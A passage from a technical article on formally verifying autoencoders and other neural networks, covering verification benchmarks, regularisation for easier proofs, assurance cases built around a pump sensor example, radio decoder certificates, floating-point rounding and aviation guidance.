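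The competition also exposes faulty tools, so without a reconstruction benchmark, errors in how a tool handles these properties could go unnoticed for longer. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Nobody knows the right answer to most problems in advance, so the organisers look for disagreements between tools and check counterexamples, but some benchmarks have known answers by design. A small reconstruction benchmark of this kind would be easy to make from networks whose worst-case errors someone has worked out by hand. For the small autoencoder, the property should fail with a limit of 2.9 and hold with a limit of 3.1.

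A limit of exactly 3 would be a poor test because of rounding. The property holds, but a computer could calculate the error at the worst input as 3.0000001 and report a violation. Ladner and colleagues describe new rules for such cases, which require a counterexample to lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output satisfies the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but the counterexample does not count as evidence against tools that reported a proof. Measuring the worst-case reconstruction error by binary search produces many such borderline cases because the search moves ever closer to the true value. Asking for an accuracy near the size of the rounding errors is therefore pointless.

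### Training networks that are easier to verify

Exact proofs become much harder beyond the 32 on-off combinations of QUGA's autoencoders. For epsilon-delta robustness, Böing used larger autoencoders with two layers of 25 neurons besides the latent code. If all of those are ReLU neurons, they alone have up to 2⁵⁰ on-off combinations, or about 10¹⁵. Exact proofs can still succeed because most of the neurons never switch within a small box.

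Most researchers respond by improving the verifier. Böing changed the training instead, arguing that the people who want a proof often control how the network is made. He added a regularising term to the training loss that penalises differences between the affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) that a ReLU network computes on neighbouring regions of its input space.

The small autoencoder has two pieces. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, both outputs are zero. Where x₁ > x₂, the outputs are 2x₁ − 2x₂ and 2x₂ − 2x₁, so every weight differs by 2 between the two pieces. The regulariser would make these two functions more similar. If they became identical, it would no longer matter whether the neuron was on or off, and the two pieces would merge into one. Even if they were only similar, one simple bound would be more likely to cover both, which probably explains part of the gain in speed.

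Böing reports speed-ups of up to 21 times in one comparison and up to 16 times in another. The regularised networks had fewer pieces, and accuracy on downstream tasks did not change. He also tried dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but verification failed for some of the networks trained with it. Dropout trains a network to work with missing neurons, which doesn't necessarily make its neighbouring pieces alike.

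A 21-fold speed-up is useful, but verification time still grows exponentially. If each additional neuron doubled that time, the speed-up would allow only about four more neurons in the same time. The gain could be greater for larger networks if the regulariser prevents many neurons from mattering, but a maximum over a few small networks is not enough evidence for that.

The regulariser also has a cost that downstream accuracy might not reveal. At its extreme, it would leave the autoencoder with a single affine function, f(x) = Wx + b. No solver would be necessary then. Over a box with centre c and margin ε, the worst error in coordinate i is

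> |cᵢ − f(c)ᵢ| + ε × Σⱼ |Iᵢⱼ − Wᵢⱼ|

where I is the identity matrix. But this network would be a linear autoencoder, and Bouman and Heskes proved that an optimally trained one perfectly reconstructs some inputs arbitrarily far from the normal data. An autoencoder that is easier to verify might therefore be worse at detecting anomalies. Anyone who plans to use the regulariser for a detector should compare its detection rate with that of the same network without the regulariser, and also with a linear autoencoder. If the linear one does just as well, it is the better choice, since its worst error takes one line of arithmetic.

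### How the network sizes compare

The autoencoders in Böing's experiments are tiny compared with the networks in the competition. The parameter counts in the first two rows follow from the layer sizes, and the others come from the 2026 competition report.

| Network | Inputs that vary | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| QUGA's autoencoders | 35 | 390 |
| Böing's larger autoencoders | 65 to 84 | 3,600 to 4,600 |
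| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 5 | 13,000 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 203,000 |
| CORA, image classifiers | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million |
| cGAN | 5 | 500,000 to 68 million |
| VGGNet16, image classifier | up to 150,528 | 138 million |

An autoencoder for MNIST with layers of 784, 128, 32, 128 and 784 values would have about 210,000 parameters, less than half as many as the smaller CORA classifiers. Its size alone should therefore not prevent verifiers built for classifiers from handling it.

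However, difficulty depends less on the number of parameters than on how many inputs vary, how far they vary, and how many neurons could be either on or off as a result. Some VGGNet16 problems change only one pixel, and cGAN has only five inputs. A box around a whole image is hard on all three counts. A proof about a decoder alone, over a few latent codes, is much closer to cGAN and is probably the most promising place to start with existing tools.

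Verifiers also may not solve every problem about a network that appears in a benchmark. For a 2026 benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make robustness provable. He then ran α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in both years, on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 problems, or about 5%.

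With CIFAR-10 and ε = 2/255, the verifier timed out on 6.6% of the images for one network and 14.3% for a wider one. With ε = 8/255, it timed out on only 1.3% for each, although the boxes were four times as wide. Training for the larger disturbance evidently made the networks easier to verify, but they classified only about 57% of undisturbed images correctly, compared with about 84% for those trained with ε = 2/255. Autoencoders probably face a similar trade-off, as CIVET's higher ordinary errors suggest.

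In a binary search for the worst-case reconstruction error, the runs with a limit close to the true value are likely to be the hardest. If a run times out, the lowest limit proved so far remains valid. For example, if a verifier proves a limit of 0.5, finds an input with an error of 0.3 and then runs out of time at 0.4, the user knows that the worst error lies between 0.3 and 0.5. That is enough for users who only need to know that the error stays below 0.6. Users who need a narrower range can split the region into smaller boxes and verify each separately, or use an ensemble such as DEAN, whose submodels stay small however large the input is.

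## What such a proof adds to an assurance case

A verifier may prove that an autoencoder's reconstruction error stays below 0.6, but someone still has to explain why 0.6 is low enough. That explanation belongs in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "the pump shuts down before it overheats", and divides it into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence a reviewer can examine, such as test results, a hazard analysis or a proof.

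A proof is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The rest of the assurance case has to connect the proof's region and property to the broad claim, and making that connection is most of the difficulty for a network trained without labels.

### From "faults are reported" to a property

Suppose a pump has a temperature sensor and a second, identical sensor beside it as a check. An autoencoder receives both readings, and the system reports a fault when the reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. Let the autoencoder be the small one with h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) and outputs (0.5h − 1, 0.5h − 1), with readings scaled so that 40 °C becomes −1 and 80 °C becomes 1. At normal temperatures it returns the mean of the two readings, so its error is half their difference. (A subtraction would do the same job, but a network this simple makes each step easy to check.)

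To verify the requirement "faults are reported", an engineer first has to decide which faults matter. A sensor can stick at an old value, drift slowly or jump. Suppose the engineer concludes from the hazard analysis that only a reading at least 10 °C away from the true temperature could do harm. That conclusion comes from knowledge of the pump, and no verifier can check it.

The network does not take the true temperature as an input, so the engineer needs a substitute for it when defining the region. The obvious choice is all pairs of readings that differ by at least 10 °C. The network's two outputs are always equal, so at least one must differ from its reading by 5 °C or more. With a threshold of 4.5 °C, a verifier proves that the detector reports every pair in the region.

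The proof is correct, but the detector violates the requirement. Healthy sensors are also slightly wrong, say by up to 1.5 °C. If the true temperature is 60 °C, the faulty sensor reads 70 °C and the healthy one reads 61.5 °C, the readings differ by only 8.5 °C, so the error is 4.25 °C and there is no alarm. The engineer chose too small a region. With a region that starts at a difference of 8.5 °C, the verifier returns this pair as a counterexample for the threshold of 4.5 °C and proves the property for a threshold of 4 °C.

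The threshold is also a judgement, although the engineer can derive it in this case. Two healthy sensors differ by at most 3 °C, which gives an error of at most 1.5 °C. Any threshold between 1.5 °C and 4.25 °C therefore rules out both false alarms and missed faults of this kind. Setting the threshold at a quantile of the training scores ignores this information, and the quantile that Böing used would classify up to a fifth of the healthy readings as faults.

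Three more judgements are easy to overlook in such a small example:

- **Distance.** Both inputs are temperatures, so comparing their errors makes sense. If the second input were a pressure, someone would have to decide how many bar count as much as one degree.
- **Reference input.** The proof about missed faults doesn't need one, because a condition defines its region. A proof that there are no false alarms near a pair such as (60 °C, 60 °C) needs someone to assert that this pair is healthy.
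- **Tolerance.** If the operators also see the autoencoder's output as a cleaned-up temperature, it can be wrong by up to 1.5 °C when both sensors are healthy. Whether that is accurate enough depends on what the operators do with it.

The proof also doesn't cover faults that shift both sensors equally, although the requirement does. If both sensors read 10 °C too high, their readings agree and the error is zero, as it is for anomalies far from the normal data that an autoencoder reconstructs perfectly. A verifier finds this counterexample if the region contains it. The assurance case then needs other evidence about such faults, perhaps that the two sensors come from different makers and are unlikely to fail together. It also needs evidence that an alarm reaches someone who can act on it.

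### Boxes, averages and cluster centres

It is easy to write the faults of a temperature sensor as inequalities, but hard to do the same for a disease in a heartbeat recording. Böing describes the same problem for a network that recognises stop signs. A full specification would have to define every possible stop sign, and with such a definition "we would likely not need any neural network in the first place". Published proofs about autoencoders therefore mostly use a box around a typical input, which is much simpler.

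The procedure needs a typical input, and Böing used class averages from labelled data. His regions therefore depended on labels, even though his autoencoders learned without them. The proofs are no weaker as statements about the networks, but a user without labels can't copy the procedure.

Another weakness of averages, which labels don't fix, is that the average of several normal signals may not be normal. Take two signals with four time steps, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which have the same spike one step apart. Their average is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), a shape that never occurs. A box with a margin of 0.25 around this average contains neither of the signals it is supposed to represent.

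A clustering algorithm, which groups similar inputs, can supply reference inputs without labels. The k-means method returns averages rather than actual recordings, so choosing the most central recording of each group is safer. Someone still has to choose the number of groups. If the training data contain unnoticed faults, one group may consist of them, and a proof of "no false alarm" around its centre would then guarantee that the detector misses a fault. An expert should therefore look at every centre, which amounts to labelling a few dozen inputs instead of thousands.

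Counting how many normal recordings lie inside the region is an important check that needs no labels. If 300 recordings that played no part in choosing the region all lie inside it, then with 95% confidence it will contain at least 99% of future recordings from the same source, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. The check would have shown that the boxes around the sine curves in QUGA's experiments exclude most of the training windows. Repeating it while the system runs requires little computation, since testing whether an input lies in a box takes two comparisons per coordinate.

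A high count still doesn't establish that the inputs in the region are normal. Böing warns that an error landscape describes the autoencoder, not the data, and this applies to every property in the field. He is less careful in his introduction, where he argues that if the anomaly score never exceeds the threshold, one can prove that "all points in a given area are non-anomalous". The proof shows only that the detector treats them as non-anomalous. In an assurance case, the claim that the inputs are in fact normal is separate and needs evidence from experts, physics or past failures.

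### Regions that a network describes

A network can also learn to describe the region. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020) with a network from Audi that computes where a car should drive next from a camera image. They wanted to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. Nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as inequalities over pixels. Allowing every possible pixel value doesn't help either, because the verifier then returns images without texture, which experts reject as irrelevant.

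Their method works as follows:

1. People label example images according to whether the road bends to the right.
2. A small extra network learns to recognise the bend from the neuron values in one of the last layers of the driving network.
3. A program records the range of each of these neuron values over the training images. Because separate ranges were often too loose, Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons.
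4. A verifier searches within these ranges for values at which the extra network recognises a right bend while the driving network steers far left.
5. While the car drives, a monitor gives a warning if a value leaves its recorded range, because the proof no longer applies there.

The proof covers only the last layers, which keeps it small enough for an exact verifier. Using images from one stretch of a German motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved the property about steering far left. They could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the cause. For some other descriptions, such as "there is traffic in the next lane", the extra network did little better than chance. Its inputs came from layers that had probably discarded this information because the driving task didn't require it.

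The proof assumes that the extra network recognises every right bend. To allow for mistakes, Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows a right bend which the extra network misses, and they offer a guarantee with probability 1 − γ. When right bends are rare, this probability can be high even if the network misses many of them. Suppose 2% of images show a right bend and the extra network misses a quarter of those. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.5%, but the proof doesn't cover a quarter of right bends. The share of right bends that the extra network misses would be a more useful measure.

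Recording and monitoring ranges requires no labels, so that part of the method also works for autoencoders. One can record the range of each value in the latent code over the normal data and add these limits to the formula for the worst-case reconstruction error, which already includes the code values as variables. The limits remove some implausible inputs from a box. They can't replace the box, because in QUGA's autoencoders an input can move arbitrarily far without changing its code. One also can't drop the early layers from the proof here, because the reconstruction error depends on the input itself.

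Realistic inputs can also be described with a generative model. The input region is then everything the generator produces from a box of codes, as in the competition benchmarks that verify a generator and a second network together. To prove a limit on reconstruction error, one would feed the generator's output into the autoencoder and also route it around the autoencoder, so that the reconstruction can be subtracted from it. The verifier would have to search only over the generator's few code variables.

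However, the proof covers only what the generator can produce. A generator trained on normal data might never produce an unusual but healthy heartbeat, and it will rarely produce faults, so it suits proofs about false alarms much better than proofs about missed anomalies. The autoencoder's own decoder would be a poor generator, because the region would then leave out whatever the network under examination has failed to learn. Measuring how close real inputs come to the generator's outputs would at least show how much the region leaves out.

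### Which judgements a classifier also needs

A specification can be missing in supervised learning too, since Cheng and colleagues worked on a supervised network and could not write down their region. The table compares the judgements each case requires.

| Judgement | Autoencoder or anomaly detector | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Which faults or disturbances matter | Needed | Needed |
| Size and shape of the region | Needed | Needed |
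| Distance between inputs | Needed | Needed |
| Reference input | Needed for local properties; someone assumes that it is normal | Needed; a label can confirm its class |
| Distance between outputs | Needed for reconstruction and stability | Not needed |
| Tolerance | Needed for reconstruction and stability | Not needed |
| Threshold | Needed for detection | Usually not needed, because the highest score decides |

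People who verify classifiers also make the first four judgements, often by adopting the ε from earlier papers. A proof with ε = 0.1 on handwritten digits depends on an assumption about which disturbances matter, and that assumption may be no better supported than the choice of a box around an average heartbeat.

An unsupervised network also requires engineers to choose a tolerance or threshold, and it gives them fewer ways to find out that a judgement was wrong. With a labelled test set, an engineer can measure how often a classifier errs inside and outside the certified regions. Without labels, a badly chosen threshold can go unnoticed until it causes the network to miss a fault. Engineers could fix much of this weakness by collecting even a small set of labelled faults for testing, and they could still train the network without them.

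### A certificate for images sent by radio

Engineers can use measurements to define the region a proof covers when they can't use labels. They have good models of radio noise, for example, so Le and colleagues could base the region for their image decoder on the physics of the radio link.

The certified property is a limit on the mean absolute error, which is the average absolute difference between the pixel values of the original image and the decoder's output. The limit must hold for every disturbance within a stated noise level and a stated error in the signal's phase. The field's usual quality measure depends on squared errors, which are harder to bound.

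Le and colleagues used two forms of linear bound propagation, DeepPoly and α-CROWN. They wrote their own library because existing ones did not support the decoder's activation function, a ReLU that keeps a small learned slope for negative values. Replacing it with an ordinary ReLU would have raised the decoder's error by 23% to 29%, so the proof would have applied to a worse network. They did replace one type of layer that α-CROWN doesn't support and retrained the decoder, with little loss of quality.

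For the radio test, they first sent 300 probe signals between two small transceivers to measure noise and phase error, and certified the decoder for those conditions. Then they sent ten images, one from each CIFAR-10 class, 30 times each. For each image, the largest observed error was between 38% and 65% of the certified limit, so no transmission violated a certificate.

This supports the model of the radio link more than it tests the worst case. The 30 transmissions of each image had almost the same error, with the worst only slightly above the median. Either the decoder makes most of this error even without noise, or the noise averages out over the 3,072 values of an image. In both cases, the transmissions were far from the most harmful disturbance in the region, so the gap between their errors and the limit doesn't show how loose the limit is.

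The certificate also depends on conditions that an assurance case would have to state:

- **The link must stay within the measured conditions.** The phase limit of 5.4 degrees is the 99th percentile of the measured values, so even during the measurement one value in a hundred lay outside it. The model also assumes that the receiver corrects the signal's strength perfectly.
- **The noise must stay inside the box.** Le and colleagues give three standard deviations as an example of the box's margin, which covers 99.7% of the noise in each coordinate. The largest decoder receives 512 coordinates. If their noise is independent, all of them stay within three standard deviations in only about 25% of transmissions. A box that holds all 512 values 99% of the time needs about 4.3 standard deviations, and the limit on the error would rise accordingly.
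- **The certificate belongs to one image.** Its region surrounds the numbers that the encoder sends for that image, and its limit measures the distance from that image.

Each certificate depends on the original image, so a receiver can't compute one for an image it is being sent. Le and colleagues conclude that a receiver could certify itself again whenever the radio conditions change, because a new certificate takes about a tenth of a second, but it could do this only for stored examples. The sender has the image and could compute the certificate if the receiver reported the current conditions.

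The tolerance is the weakest part of the argument that this certificate supports a safety requirement. Le and colleagues motivate their work with the example of a vehicle that misjudges an obstacle in a degraded camera image. The largest certified tolerance in the radio test was 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 32-by-32-pixel image stays within this tolerance even if a black patch of 11 by 11 pixels, large enough to remove an obstacle, turns white.

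At a phase error of 10 degrees, 192 of 350 cases were proved safe, but with still looser error limits of 0.25 to 0.40. If an image's pixel values are spread evenly between black and white, a decoder that ignores the radio signal and always returns plain grey has an error of 0.25. A proof that the error stays below 0.3 therefore doesn't show that the decoder uses the signal at all. A limit on the largest error within any small patch of the image would come closer to the requirement.

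### What rounding does to a proof

A deployed network calculates with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so it can violate a property proved for exact real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the SoftSign activation function, x / (|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic its value never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

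*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines how much such errors matter for classifiers. It studies a formally verified certifier that calculates without rounding. The certifier multiplies a Lipschitz constant by the size of the disturbance and checks that the leading class's score is ahead by more than the product. The constant usually overstates the network's sensitivity, so one might hope that this slack absorbs the rounding.

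Murray found false certificates on all three image classifiers he tested, but only for disturbances with a Euclidean length of at most about 0.000002. At the sizes people normally certify, between 0.141 and 0.3, his search found no false certificate for any test image. The search was incomplete, so it doesn't rule them out.

Murray then deliberately added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic, the two changes cancel almost entirely. In 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding erases small differences between scores. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a nearby image that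 the running network classified differently. On CIFAR-10, the same change produced false certificates for 7.9% of the approved images.

An ordinary network is therefore unlikely to cause trouble at ordinary disturbance sizes, but an assurance case shouldn't rely on this if the network comes from a supplier the user doesn't fully trust. To address this, Murray calculates a limit on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the region, and requires that much extra margin. His certifier does this in milliseconds per input. It covers classifiers with ReLU neurons, but the theory excludes smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

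The same idea is simple to apply to reconstruction. Write f for the exact network and f̂ for the one that runs. If rounding never moves an output by more than ρ, and t is the proven limit on the reconstruction error, then for each coordinate

> |xᵢ − f̂(x)ᵢ| ≤ |xᵢ − f(x)ᵢ| + |f(x)ᵢ − f̂(x)ᵢ| ≤ t + ρ

The user adds ρ to a proven upper limit, or subtracts it from the smallest error when the property concerns missed anomalies. Calculating the score and comparing it with the threshold adds a little more rounding. In the pump example, the smallest error of a faulty pair is 4.25 °C and the threshold is 4 °C, so rounding would have to lower the error by 0.25 °C to hide a fault. If a user sets the requirement exactly at the limit that a binary search returned, there is no margin for rounding.

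Verifying the program itself would avoid the separate calculation, since software verifiers can handle floating-point numbers directly, but they are not ready for this job. Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts. On average, a verifier gave the correct verdict on 11% and the wrong one on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. The verifiers could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

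A wrong "safe" verdict is worse for an assurance case than no verdict, so for now it is more realistic to combine a proof over real numbers with a bound on the rounding error. The bound has to match the deployed number format. In Murray's experiments, false certificates appeared at disturbances of up to 0.009 in 16-bit arithmetic, thousands of times larger than in 32-bit arithmetic. Compressing the weights to a shorter format after verification produces a different network that needs its own proof, as does every retrained version.

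### What aviation guidance covers

Aviation has some of the most developed guidance on evidence for machine learning, but its documents differ on whether they cover autoencoders.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its guidance as a series of concept papers. Issue 02 covers machine learning that assists people or cooperates with them. The proposed Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that may operate without a person present. EASA (2026) calls Issue 03 the final concept paper under its current roadmap.

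EASA has also begun to turn this guidance into rules. Its proposal sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers data-driven systems with supervised and unsupervised learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. The proposed rules would therefore cover an autoencoder that monitors a sensor.

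An unsupervised neural network would probably fall outside the first issue of the aviation industry's own standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, which the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing jointly. According to their committee's presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn in supervised mode and don't change after training, a restriction meant to limit risk. The first issue also stops at design assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, so it excludes functions whose failure would have the most serious consequences.

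The standard is also late. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also lists a separate report on reinforcement learning, planned for 2027, but none on unsupervised learning. NASA's 2024 report on evidence for learned aircraft components also focuses on fixed networks trained offline with supervised learning.

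A manufacturer might argue that an autoencoder learns in supervised mode, because each training input is its own target. The argument is stronger for a denoising autoencoder, whose training pairs consist of a noisy signal and a clean one. But it would not satisfy the purpose of the standard. The committee's presentation takes a performance-based approach, in which "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". An engineer can measure this performance on test pairs if the network predicts a clean signal. An anomaly detector's performance at a threshold consists of its rates of false alarms and missed faults, and measuring the rate of missed faults requires examples of faults.

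Formal proofs could fill part of that gap. In the pump example, inequalities that describe dangerous disagreements between the sensors replace labelled faults, and the proof covers every disagreement they describe. A regulator would still have to accept the hazard analysis behind those inequalities. Regulators already review hazard analyses for conventional equipment, and SAE International and EUROCAE still require them for systems that use machine learning.
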